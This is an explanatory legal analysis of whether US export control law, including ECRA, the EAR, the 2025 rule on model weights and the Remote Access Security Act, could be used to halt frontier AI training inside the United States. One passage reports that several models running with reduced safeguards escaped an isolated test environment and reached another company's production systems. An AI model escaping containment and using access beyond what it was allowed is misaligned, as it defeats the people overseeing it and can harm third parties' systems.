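# Using US export control law to restrict frontier AI training inside the United States

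## What US export control law is, and what would count as halting AI training

United States export control law governs what may leave the country and who may receive it. It covers weapons, as well as civilian goods, software and technical knowledge with military uses. It also applies to some activity inside the country, such as showing controlled technology to a foreign national in an American office. The main statute for civilian items is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system day to day.

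No export statute mentions the training of AI models. To train a model, a developer uses thousands of chips to adjust billions of numbers until the model works, and a US company can do all of this inside the United States. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export order telling Anthropic, a US developer, to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every foreign national. Both were frontier models, among the most capable then available. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and switched both models off for everyone worldwide. The order applied to finished models, which raises the question of how far an administration could use export law to stop a company from training new ones.

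Officials look to export law mostly because it is already available. Unlike earlier export control laws, ECRA has no expiry date, so the Commerce Department can use it without a new vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) recounts that Congress let the previous statute lapse, and that for most of the years from 1994 to 2018 presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers. Commerce can also act very quickly by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without a published rule. Anthropic received its order at 5:21 in the afternoon and announced the shutdown the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggested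 that, unless the government considers broader safety regulation of AI, Commerce may have nothing to use except private, one-off directives of this kind.

### The statute, the regulations and the agency

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) discusses ECRA alongside the Arms Export Control Act, under which the State Department licenses weapons, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which the Treasury runs sanctions. Those two statutes and the Defense Production Act grant different powers from ECRA, with different conditions.

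ECRA itself gives the President two kinds of authority, both in the section titled *Authority of the President*. The first is over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, meaning commodities, software and technology. A reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use inside a foreign country. The second is over the activities of US persons, wherever they are, in connection with six subjects that Congress named: nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Building an AI model is not one of the six, so an official who wants to stop a training run has to either find an item and a transfer of that item, or tie the work of the American staff to one of those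 subjects.

In another line of that section, which matters more for laboratories, Congress told the President to prohibit unauthorized technology transfers to foreign persons "in the United States or outside the United States". The regulations carry this out through the "deemed export" rule, under which a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is treated as exporting it to that person's country. Many AI researchers are foreign persons under this rule, which excludes citizens, permanent residents and protected refugees.

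Congress also set out the purposes of export controls in a policy statement in the U.S. Code, parts of which help officials who want to restrict training and parts of which help companies that object. Officials may use the controls only after fully considering the effect on the economy, and only to the extent necessary to protect national security or to further foreign policy. One listed purpose is to control the release of items for use in attacks on critical infrastructure, which could support controls on a model that can break into computer systems. But the next paragraph commits the government to keeping American leadership in science and technology, and to applying controls in a way that avoids damaging it. Officials may use the authority only to further all the listed objectives. An order openly aimed at stopping Americans from building something would fit that text badly, so the stated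 aim would have to be keeping something out of foreign hands, with any effect on American training as a by-product.

BIS implements the statute through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations center on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Nearly all American items not on the list are still subject to the EAR, and BIS can restrict them because of who wants them or how they will be used.

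### How a control works

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* is a guide for exporters working out their obligations. BIS tells them to start by asking what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

The exporter classifies the item by finding its ECCN, if it has one. The transfer may then require a license because of the combination of ECCN and destination country, the end use, or the end user. If a license is required and no exception applies, the exporter must apply to BIS for one, and the transfer is unlawful until BIS approves it.

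Reviewing a license application takes longer than issuing an is-informed letter. As the Congressional Research Service describes the process, Commerce has nine days after registering an application to take a first step, such as granting it, giving notice of denial or referring it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may all review it. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and silence counts as no objection. If the departments disagree, the dispute goes up through three levels of committee and can end with the President. The committees must finish within 90 days of registration, but officials can pause the time limits on an application, and the President has no deadline. If BIS denies a license, it must give its legal basis, and the applicant can appeal, for instance by showing that foreign suppliers sell something comparable.

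Ninety days is a long time in AI development. A company that needs permission from BIS before an engineer may look at a model loses weeks even if BIS eventually approves the application.

Punishment comes last. Commerce can bring an administrative case against a violator, and the Justice Department can prosecute.

In an ordinary case, a cloud company in Shanghai orders advanced AI chips from an American supplier. The chips fall under ECCN 3A090, the entry for advanced computing chips, and need a license for export to China. They would also need one if they were delivered to the buyer's branch in Dublin. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that the requirement covers shipments to roughly forty countries (five more since November 2026), as well as shipments anywhere to companies headquartered in China. The supplier therefore applies to BIS for a license. If BIS refuses, shipping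 the chips is illegal, whatever they are used for.

If the buyer is instead an American laboratory with a data center in Texas, the chips and their ECCN are the same, but the supplier needs no license because the chips never leave the country and no foreign buyer receives them. The basic difficulty with using export law against domestic training is that a frontier laboratory uses the industry's most tightly controlled goods at home.

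*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces how the controls were extended to AI in stages. They covered chips bound for China in October 2022, the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, and access to running models in June 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS never enforced the weights rule and formally removed it in November 2026, in the same measure that tightened controls on data centers renting computing power to Chinese companies. Each of these steps concerned what foreigners could obtain, and none forbade an American company to train a model in the United States.

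Proposals to widen the law have kept the same focus. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes a House bill, the ENFORCE Act, that would expressly authorize BIS to require licenses for exporting AI systems, on the view that the agency lacked a clear legal framework for doing so. As described there, the bill covers exports and Americans working with foreign laboratories, so its plain terms would still not cover domestic training.

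### What a training run needs

Whether export law could stop a training run depends on what the run needs: chips, people, code and weights, and money.

The chips sit together in a data center and work on the same model for weeks or months. They are scarce, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about ninety per cent of frontier computing power. This makes American chip controls a serious obstacle for a foreign laboratory, but an American laboratory already has its chips on site, so there may be nothing left to export.

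People design the training run, monitor it, and repair it when it fails, which happens regularly in runs of this size. The deemed export rule gives officials a possible way to restrict this work, because the law treats a laboratory with foreign researchers as a place where exports might happen every day. Those researchers would be hard to replace. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski.

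The code includes the software that runs the training and the methods researchers have developed, often at great expense. The weights exist in rough form from the first hour of a run, and the laboratory saves copies as they improve. Code and weights are the inputs that staff must handle to do their work, so a control on either one in effect limits who may work on the model.

ECRA gives BIS control over items, which do not include money, so BIS cannot control a laboratory's funding directly. But laboratories need a lot of it. Woodward and Rogoyski use figures in which the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and they consider the laboratories commercially fragile because investment far exceeds earnings. Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. An order that cut a laboratory off from its foreign customers would reduce its revenue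 and might deter investors from funding the next training run, but this would be a slow and uncertain way to halt training.

### Four things a government might stop

A government that wants to "shut down" an AI model or laboratory could be trying to stop any of four things: a training run, which makes a new model; staff access, which lets particular employees see or operate a model; internal use, where the company runs a model for its own research, coding or testing; or public release, which lets customers use it.

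An order can restrict one of these without restricting the others. The June 2026 order, as Anthropic described it, covered foreign customers and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic mentioned no limit on training or on internal use by its American employees. In principle, those employees could have spent the following weeks training a successor.

The distinction matters because the danger that worries an official may not come from public release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had escaped from a test environment the company believed was isolated and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski use the episode to argue that regulators focus too much on the terms of release and too little on how a company deploys and contains a model. A ban on release would not have prevented the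 escape, and neither would a ban on foreign access, unless the people running the test happened to be foreign nationals.

Still, the four are connected in practice. The engineers who lose access to a finished model may also be the ones running the next training run. If a laboratory relies on its newest model to write code, limiting internal use slows the training of its successor. An indirect route to a halt is therefore worth taking seriously, even though the direct one looks closed.

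A de facto halt is a stop to training that happens because a company cannot lawfully or practically continue, even though no order forbids training itself. The definition depends on the effect, not on what the official intended. Delay alone does not count, so the government has not halted a run if a laboratory has to take its foreign engineers off it and finishes two months late. It has done so if the remaining staff cannot keep the run going and no license is coming.

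Public access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended in this indirect way in June 2026. The order applied to foreigners, but Americans lost access too because the company had no quick way to tell users apart. A company that had already checked its users' nationality might have kept its American customers online. Similarly, how much an order disrupts training would depend partly on how well the laboratory has prepared for it, and every laboratory has had reason to prepare since the June order.

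An official who wanted a halt by this route would have to get through six steps, and the company's lawyers would test each one.

| Step | Question |
|---|---|
| Find conduct that the statute covers | Does anything that happens during a training run inside the United States count as an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer? |
| Choose an item to control | Can BIS control the chips, the code, the weights or the model itself? |
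| Impose the control | Can Commerce act at once against one company, without a published rule? |
| License or refuse | Which people and chips would a refusal keep out of the run, and could the laboratory train without them? |
| Enforce | What can BIS do to an American company that carries on? |
| Survive a challenge | Could a court undo the order, and how soon? |

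## What counts as an export inside the United States

Nearly everything a frontier laboratory owns is "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations). In the part of the regulations titled *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the phrase to all items in the United States, apart from exceptions such as published information. But BIS warns in the same part that an item can be subject to the EAR without anyone needing a license for it. A license is required only if someone exports, reexports or transfers the item, or does work that falls under the separate power over US persons' activities.

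### Sending an item abroad, or showing it to a foreign person

The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines "export" in two parts. The first covers shipping or transmitting an item out of the country in any manner. Flying a rack of chips to Dublin is an export, and so is copying model weights from California to a server there. No sale is required, because the controls apply whatever the nature of the transaction. Congress included arrangements within a single company among its examples, so a laboratory that moves weights to its own Dublin office is also exporting them.

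Under BIS rules, a company can send or store unclassified technology or software abroad without exporting it if strong end-to-end encryption protects it, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and the company does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Storing an encrypted backup of a model in Ireland may therefore not be an export. If the software itself would need a license, giving a foreign recipient the decryption key also needs one whenever the company knows that doing so would release the software.

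The second part of the definition, the deemed export rule, is easy to trigger. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either one with a foreign person in speech or writing. If a Canadian engineer works at a laboratory in San Francisco and a colleague opens the source code of the training software on her screen, the laboratory has exported that code to Canada. If he explains to her over lunch how to rescue a run that keeps crashing, he may have exported technology as well. Whether the laboratory needed a license depends on how BIS controls that code or technology and what it requires for Canada.

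Only technology and source code count, however. BIS's definition expressly excludes object code, the compiled form that machines run and people cannot easily read. The same engineer could run a compiled training program without receiving an export, as long as nothing on her screen revealed the technology behind it. She could also use the chips without receiving an export, because operating a chip does not teach her how to make one.

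If everyone on the team is a US citizen, there is no export to license. BIS's list of activities that are not exports includes transferring technology or software between people in the United States, if the recipient is not a foreign person, and shipping items between US states and territories.

BIS might try to delete those exclusions, since they are only regulations and BIS notes that this part of the EAR describes how far it has used its authority, not how far the authority goes. A government lawyer could add that Congress wrote that "export" *includes* the two parts, rather than *means* them, which might leave room for a third. That is probably the best textual argument for controlling a purely domestic transfer, but it is weak. An American who hands software to another American in Texas is not exporting it in any ordinary sense of the word, and Congress stretched that sense only to cover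 showing code to a foreign person inside the country.

### Transfers between American companies

The official cannot use the term "in-country transfer" to reach activity inside the United States. Congress, this time using the word *means*, defined it as a change in the end use or end user of an item "within the same foreign country", and BIS repeats the definition in the EAR. If a laboratory in California rents a second data center from a company in Virginia and copies a half-trained model to it, the model may have a new user, but the copying is not an in-country transfer because the United States is not a foreign country.

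Foreign ownership makes little difference. A company is a foreign person only if it is neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there, so the laboratory could also give the model to the American subsidiary of a Japanese group. The laboratory would have to consider the subsidiary's foreign employees, but not its Japanese parent.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic caused some confusion about whether passing a model from one American company to another requires a license. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce required a license for any "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" of the Mythos and Fable models. In the EAR, "transfer (in-country)" means a transfer within a foreign country. It would cover a customer in London passing a model to another firm in London, but not Anthropic serving a bank in Ohio. Commerce could not have changed that meaning by letter, because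 the word "foreign" is in the statute.

BIS has since broadened the term in a different way. In its November 2026 rule on chips in overseas data centers, it took the position that a change from a permitted end use to a prohibited one is an in-country transfer, even if the chips don't move, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If BIS could apply the same idea in Texas, it could call the start of a dangerous training run a change of end use and require a license for it. That would be a real licensing system for training. The only obstacle is that an in-country transfer has to take place within a foreign country.

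### Activities of US persons

The government can control US persons' activities even when no item is involved and nothing is transferred. Congress defined a US person to include any person in the United States, so a Canadian engineer working there is a US person when she does the work herself, even though she is a foreign person when a colleague shows code to her.

BIS exercises most of this power through section 744.6 of the EAR. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (eCFR, text as of August 2026) forbids US persons to "support" certain weapons work and certain foreign services without a license. The six subjects Congress named compare with a training run as follows.

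| Subject in the statute | What section 744.6 restricts | Could training fall under it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | Support for work on them in or by most countries outside a list of exempt ones | Only if the laboratory knows it is helping such a program |
| Missiles | Support for work on them in or by listed countries | Only if the laboratory knows it is helping such a program |
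| Chemical or biological weapons | Support for work on them anywhere in the world | Arguable for a model with dangerous skills |
| Whole plants for chemical weapons precursors | Support for building or running them outside a group of partner countries | Very unlikely |
| Foreign maritime nuclear projects | Nothing in this section | No |
| Foreign military, security or intelligence services | Support for military intelligence in or for listed countries, including China and Russia | Yes, if the model is for such a customer |

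"Support" includes performing any contract, service or employment that a person knows "may assist or benefit" the forbidden end use, and being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge. The wording was narrower in 2009, when BIS quoted the provision in an opinion on cloud computing. The service then had to "directly assist" the weapons work.

The military intelligence restriction is the clearest example of how this power could stop training in the United States. If China's military intelligence service hired an American laboratory to train a model in Texas, the laboratory would need a license, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial. However, officials cannot count on such a case arising.

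BIS can widen this category. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added military intelligence to the rules. In December 2022 Congress amended the statute to cover foreign military, security and intelligence services generally. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed using this wider power to cover military users, military production and intelligence agencies. The text in force in August 2026 did not include that change. If BIS adopted the proposal, it could require a license for a laboratory's contract with a foreign army, but still not for a model trained for the general market.

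The official has a better argument with biological weapons, because that restriction isn't limited to a list of countries. If a company's own tests suggested that its next model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, the official could argue that the company now knows its work may assist somebody's weapon. BIS can also notify a US person that a license is required because an activity "could involve" this kind of support. It has used that power aggressively before, when it restricted Americans from servicing factories in China that make advanced chips. Its theory was that the work could support weapons of mass destruction, even though advanced chips are about as general-purpose as AI models.

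This argument has serious problems. The statute covers activities relating to "specific" weapons, and training a general-purpose model that some unknown person might misuse is hard to fit under that wording. Training also doesn't help anyone build a weapon while the model stays on the company's servers, so it would be more natural to restrict the model's release. And the chip notice concerned items going to or used in China and other listed countries, with an exclusion for individual Americans working for companies headquartered in the United States. The biological weapons theory is reasonable if a company plans to release a model it knows to be dangerous without safeguards, but it is a weak basis for stopping the training run.

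### The advisory opinions on cloud computing

Laboratories mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights. A customer in Paris can send a model a question through an API, an interface for outside software, and get an answer while the weights stay on an American server. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export would then be the weights, the running of the model, or the capability itself. Officials wrote the rules for one party handing an identifiable item to another, and he thinks they fit awkwardly with a model that responds in real time.

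BIS addressed the older version of this problem in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's question about how the rules apply to it. Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that providing computing capacity for customers to store data or run programs is a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the customer. The provider does not become the exporter of whatever the customer produces, and it does not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

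BIS attached limits even then. A provider does export something if it sends the customer controlled software, nonpublic instructions, or nonpublic consulting advice. The controls on US persons also apply to the service, so a provider that knowingly helped a restricted missile program would need a license even if it shipped nothing.

In January 2011 BIS decided that a cloud provider does not need deemed export licenses for the foreign administrators who maintain its systems, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) recounts. The decision is less useful to a laboratory, because its foreign engineers work directly with its own code, while a cloud provider's administrators maintain systems that hold customers' data.

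The third opinion covers the situation closest to that of an AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned applications that foreign users run on an American server without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, and therefore no basis for a license requirement. This applied even when the users were foreign governments and the application was a type of encryption software that BIS restricts when governments receive copies. BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context", but did not explain.

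Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that the first two opinions covered only a narrow range of situations and left the burden of compliance on the customer. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) described the 2009 reasoning as a bit at odds with normal export principles. The industry relied on the opinions anyway, and all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

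### The Remote Access Security Act

Many in Congress evidently thought that the opinions interpreted the law correctly and that the law needed changing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would make remote access a third subject of control under ECRA, alongside transfers of items and the activities of US persons. In the House debate on January 12, 2026, printed in the Congressional Record, the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that the laws "do not explicitly cover" it. The bill passed the House that day by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

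The Senate has not passed the bill, which went to its Banking Committee. In late November, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) still described it as passed only by the House, while lawmakers looked for ways to add other chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. If the Senate does not act on the House bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

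The House-passed definition covers access by any foreign person, through a network, from somewhere other than where the item is, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That is much wider than Chinese companies renting chips, which is what members mostly talked about. One cosponsor told the House that the text covered foreign persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the definition has no list of countries.

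The foreign person does not have to be abroad, either. The Canadian engineer in San Francisco who runs a compiled program on chips in Texas would fit the definition, although she probably receives no export by doing that today. Under the Act, Commerce could require a license before she used the cluster. This would give Commerce a far better tool against a laboratory that depends on foreign staff, but it would still have no power over her American colleagues.

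### The position Commerce took in 2026

Commerce acted without waiting for the Senate, first in the June letter, which Mayer Brown reads as treating API access to Anthropic's models as a "release". The November BIS rule also targeted rented computing power. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of that rule, and notes that the agency had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute.

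Commerce's best argument is that the model's answers can be exports. The statute defines technology to include information, in tangible or intangible form, that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item. If someone in another country asks for working attack code and the model supplies it, information has left the United States even if the weights have not. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers it arguable that outputs useful for cyberattacks are technology in this sense. The 2014 opinion left that possibility open. The 2009 opinion is also easier to distinguish than it first appears, because the company in that case could not see what its customers were running, whereas a laboratory supplies the model that produces the answers.

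Commerce can also point to existing BIS controls on access. An American who makes certain encryption software available for transfer to people abroad without adequate precautions has exported it, even if no one downloads a copy. Since December 2024, a license key that lets a customer use a piece of software has carried the same controls as the software. An API key similarly lets a customer use a model. Congress also said in a statement of policy in the U.S. Code that the release of critical technologies to foreign persons should be regulated "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction".

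The case against treating remote use as an export is simpler. An export is a transmission of the item, and a model that stays on its server has not been transmitted. A release has to reveal technology or source code, and a customer who asks a model to fix a spreadsheet learns nothing about how the model works. The encryption rule is about making copies available, and it applies to one class of software for which BIS wrote a special definition. If remote use were already an export, the House would not have needed to add it to the statute as a separate subject. Lawmakers were still describing a gap two weeks after the June letter, when IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reported on a new bill whose sponsors complained that adversaries could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy.

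The second reading is better for rented chips, because the customer gets computing power and no information from the provider. For models, the right reading probably depends on the output. Commerce has a decent argument that a particular answer containing controlled technology is an export when it goes to a foreign user. It has a much weaker argument that every answer to a foreign user is an export, and a ban on all foreign use needs something like that broader claim. Rozenshtein suggests that the government would have to defend such a ban as a precaution, by arguing that the company's filters cannot reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on how well the filters work, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

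None of this helps an official much in restricting training itself, because even the widest reading requires a foreign person at the other end of the connection. In the table below, "covered" means the law treats the act as an export or a regulated activity. Whether a covered act needs a license depends on the item, the country and any order in force.

| Activity | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
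| US citizens train a model on chips in the United States | Not covered | Nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives technology or source code. The exception is knowing support for the listed weapons or foreign military intelligence. |
| A laboratory moves a half-trained model to another American company's data center | Not covered | An in-country transfer has to take place in a foreign country. |
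| A foreign engineer in the United States reads the laboratory's private source code | Covered | This is a deemed export to the engineer's country. |
| A foreign engineer in the United States runs compiled training software without seeing source code or technology | Not covered | Object code is outside the deemed export rule. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce control this. |
| The company copies weights to a server abroad | Covered | This is a transmission out of the country, though properly encrypted storage can be exempt. |
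| A foreign company rents chips in an American data center to train its own model | Disputed | BIS called this a service in 2009. Its reasoning in 2026 points the other way, but the November rule applies only to data centers abroad. |
| Foreign customers use a finished model through an API | Disputed | Commerce treated this as a release in June 2026, against the reasoning of its earlier opinions. |

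## Which part of an AI system can be controlled: the 2025 rule on model weights

Even when the law covers a transfer, such as a foreign engineer in San Francisco reading private code, an official still has to name the item that needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published a rule doing this for AI models only once. In January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which lawyers usually call the AI Diffusion Rule, added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) described these as the first export controls on model weights. The entry is now gone, but its text is still the best guide to how a control on models would work. BIS chose some of the limits that kept the entry from applying to domestic training, and it could choose differently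 next time.

### What there is to control

The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, so a control on part of an AI system could affect a laboratory's own staff only if that part is classified as technology or source code.

| Part of the system | Probable classification | Effect of a control inside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of the training software | Software, in source form | Foreign engineers could need a license to read it |
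| Training know-how | Technology | Foreign engineers could need a license to learn it, even in conversation |
| Weights | Disputed, though BIS chose technology | Foreign engineers could need a license to receive a copy |
| The model as a whole | Unclear, because it combines software and weights | Depends on which part a foreign person receives |
| Outputs | Depends on what the answer contains | Only answers containing controlled technology or source code would count |

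Most of a laboratory's private code and know-how falls into EAR99, the class for unlisted items, which a company can send to most countries without a license. BIS lists technology for designing and making AI servers in ECCN 4E001, but left out technology for using them. That entry therefore does not control an engineer's knowledge of how to keep thousands of chips working on one model, although a training run depends on it.

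Entry 4E001 also covers technology for developing "intrusion software" (programs that get past a computer's defenses), with exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. If a model explains to a foreign user how to write such a program, its output might fall under this entry.

Weights are the hardest part of an AI system to classify. They probably fit best as "technology," which includes information needed to use an item, because a model without its trained weights produces nonsense. They are not source code, because people don't write them and can't usefully read them. They resemble object code in that only a machine can use them, but object code consists of instructions, while weights are numbers that a separate program multiplies.

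BIS did not describe model weights consistently. In its explanation of the rule, it called AI models "software programs", but it gave the weights an E number, which marks an entry for technology, and called them "technology" in that entry. If a company persuaded a court that weights are object code, its foreign employees could handle them freely, and a control would apply only when the weights left the country.

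Even if weights are classified as technology, a release has to reveal that technology, and an engineer who scrolls through a file of billions of numbers learns nothing about how the model works. BIS could answer that the numbers themselves are the technology. That argument is convincing if she copies the file to her laptop, because she then has the whole model, but less convincing if she only starts a program that loads the weights on a server in Texas and never opens the file.

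In its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the government avoided this problem by claiming control over the models as a whole. That is simpler for the government, but the company has to work out whether its foreign staff are barred from the weights, the code, or any use of the models.

### Why BIS chose weights

BIS chose weights because they are the hardest part of an AI system for outsiders to replace. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and a competitor can reverse engineer much of the rest. But producing the weights for an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, so a government that stole only the code would still need those chips to get a working model.

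Anyone who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with, say, a chemical weapon. Theft of the weights is also permanent, because the thief can copy the file anywhere in the world. BIS therefore considered even one lost copy an extreme risk.

These are good reasons for keeping weights away from foreign governments and terrorists, but much weaker reasons for stopping an American company from producing them, because they all concern what happens when the weights get out. An official who used a control on weights to halt training would have to argue that the laboratory could not keep the finished model secure.

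### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The entry covered the weights of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations", meaning individual mathematical calculations. BIS used the amount of computing as a proxy for ability because models of a given design generally perform better when trained with more computing. Developers also set a computing budget before they start training, which gives them a rough idea of whether a model will reach the threshold.

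The proxy is crude, and BIS accepted that better measures might come along. BIS gave a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences as an example of a dangerous model, but the rule would have left out such specialized models because they generally need far less computing than 10²⁶ operations.

BIS used a simple case, a model with N parameters (weights), to explain how to count operations. Processing one piece of training data takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes another 4N. Each piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and D pieces take 6ND.

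For a language model, a piece of data is a token, a word or part of a word. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the threshold. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, released in July 2025, five times the threshold.

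Laboratories seldom publish how many operations they use in training, but a rough estimate is possible from their chips. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. If a laboratory gets 40 per cent of that in practice, 100,000 of these chips perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The largest laboratories in 2026 have more computing power than that, so a frontier model trained from scratch would very probably exceed the rule's threshold.

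The total included fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular work, but not collecting and sorting the training data. BIS also tried to stop companies from keeping the total low by having a large model write the training data for a small one. If more than ten per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well.

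This could extend the entry to quite small models. Suppose a laboratory used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a small customer-service model, mostly on text written by its unpublished flagship, which took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The small model's total was at least 3.2 × 10²⁶, so the entry covered it. When several unpublished models supplied data, the developer counted only the training operations of the one that took the most, and counted no operation twice.

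A model reaches the threshold partway through its training, and the weights saved before that point are not controlled. In a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, ECCN 4E091 would cover nothing until a fifth of the training was done, which is a problem for an official who wants to interrupt the run. BIS could solve this by covering any run *planned* to exceed the threshold, but that would come much closer to openly regulating training.

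### Licenses, exceptions and foreign-made weights

BIS required a license to send covered weights to any country. It made a large exception for companies headquartered in the United States or in eighteen foreign places, including Canada, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and much of Western Europe. These companies could receive weights without a license almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia.

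The receiving facility also had to meet strict security conditions. The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required the facility's operator to store the weights on machines that no other organization used, limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those machines, and vet staff with access to the data center.

An American laboratory could therefore have put its weights in its own secure data center in Brazil. It would have needed a license to send them to a Brazilian company, and BIS would have presumed denial. BIS's explanation of the rule was inconsistent about companies headquartered in the favored places. One passage said BIS would presume approval for them, but an earlier one said the presumption of denial applied to every application for weights. The binding text applied that presumption only to companies headquartered outside the favored places.

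BIS also claimed control over weights produced abroad through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. BIS treated the controlled chips and servers in a foreign data center as major components of a plant. If a French company trained a model of this size in Paris on such chips, the weights were subject to American export rules, even if no American had worked on them. A US laboratory could not have escaped the rule by moving its training to Norway.

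In one part of the rule, BIS restricted training itself. Companies could apply for a general authorization to receive large numbers of chips at foreign data centers. Those that accepted it promised not to train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 outside the favored places without permission. They also could not rent out computing for such training to companies headquartered outside those places. The United States was one of the favored places, so the promise did not restrict training there.

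Under a later sentence in the same conditions, authorized companies could still offer foreign customers access to finished models, and BIS would prohibit this only if it put "equivalent restrictions" on computing resources based in the United States. Officials had evidently at least considered limiting the use of chips at home. But BIS could impose this condition because the company wanted chips that BIS could otherwise refuse to let out of the country. An American laboratory buying chips for use in Texas does not need permission to export them.

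### What the rule would have meant for a laboratory at home

Under the 2025 rule, a laboratory could have trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations in Texas, kept the weights there and sold access over the internet without a license from BIS. BIS said it was placing no new restrictions on access through an API, and it presented continued foreign access to the best models as an advantage of controlling weights.

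The laboratory's foreign employees could also have kept working. The rule applied to deemed exports, but AGORA's copy of the text contains an exemption for "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or the other favored places. The exemption depended on where the employer had its headquarters, so it covered a Chinese citizen working in San Francisco as well as a Canadian one. It probably would not have covered a visiting academic or a summer intern, which could have been inconvenient but would hardly have stopped a training run.

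BIS came closest to restricting domestic training in a warning to cloud companies. It added a "red flag", its term for a circumstance that should make an exporter suspicious. The red flag applied to anyone providing computing to help train a covered model for a customer whose headquarters or parent company was outside the favored places. An example would be an American cloud company renting chips in Texas for such training to the US subsidiary of an Indian group. Giving the finished weights to the subsidiary was not an export, but BIS saw a substantial risk that the subsidiary would send them to its parent in India without a license. The cloud company might then have aided a violation.

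The warning did not forbid the training, but the cloud company had to ask whether its customer meant to export the model, and then either apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A cautious company might have turned the customer away, so some foreign-owned developers could have had trouble renting chips, while laboratories headquartered in the United States would not have faced the same suspicion.

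When BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, it issued a narrower warning. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS told exporters to be suspicious when cloud companies used advanced chips to train models for companies headquartered in China or other countries under arms embargoes, because the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning has a stronger legal basis than the rule, since BIS can control American support for those uses even without an export, but it covers a much smaller group of customers.

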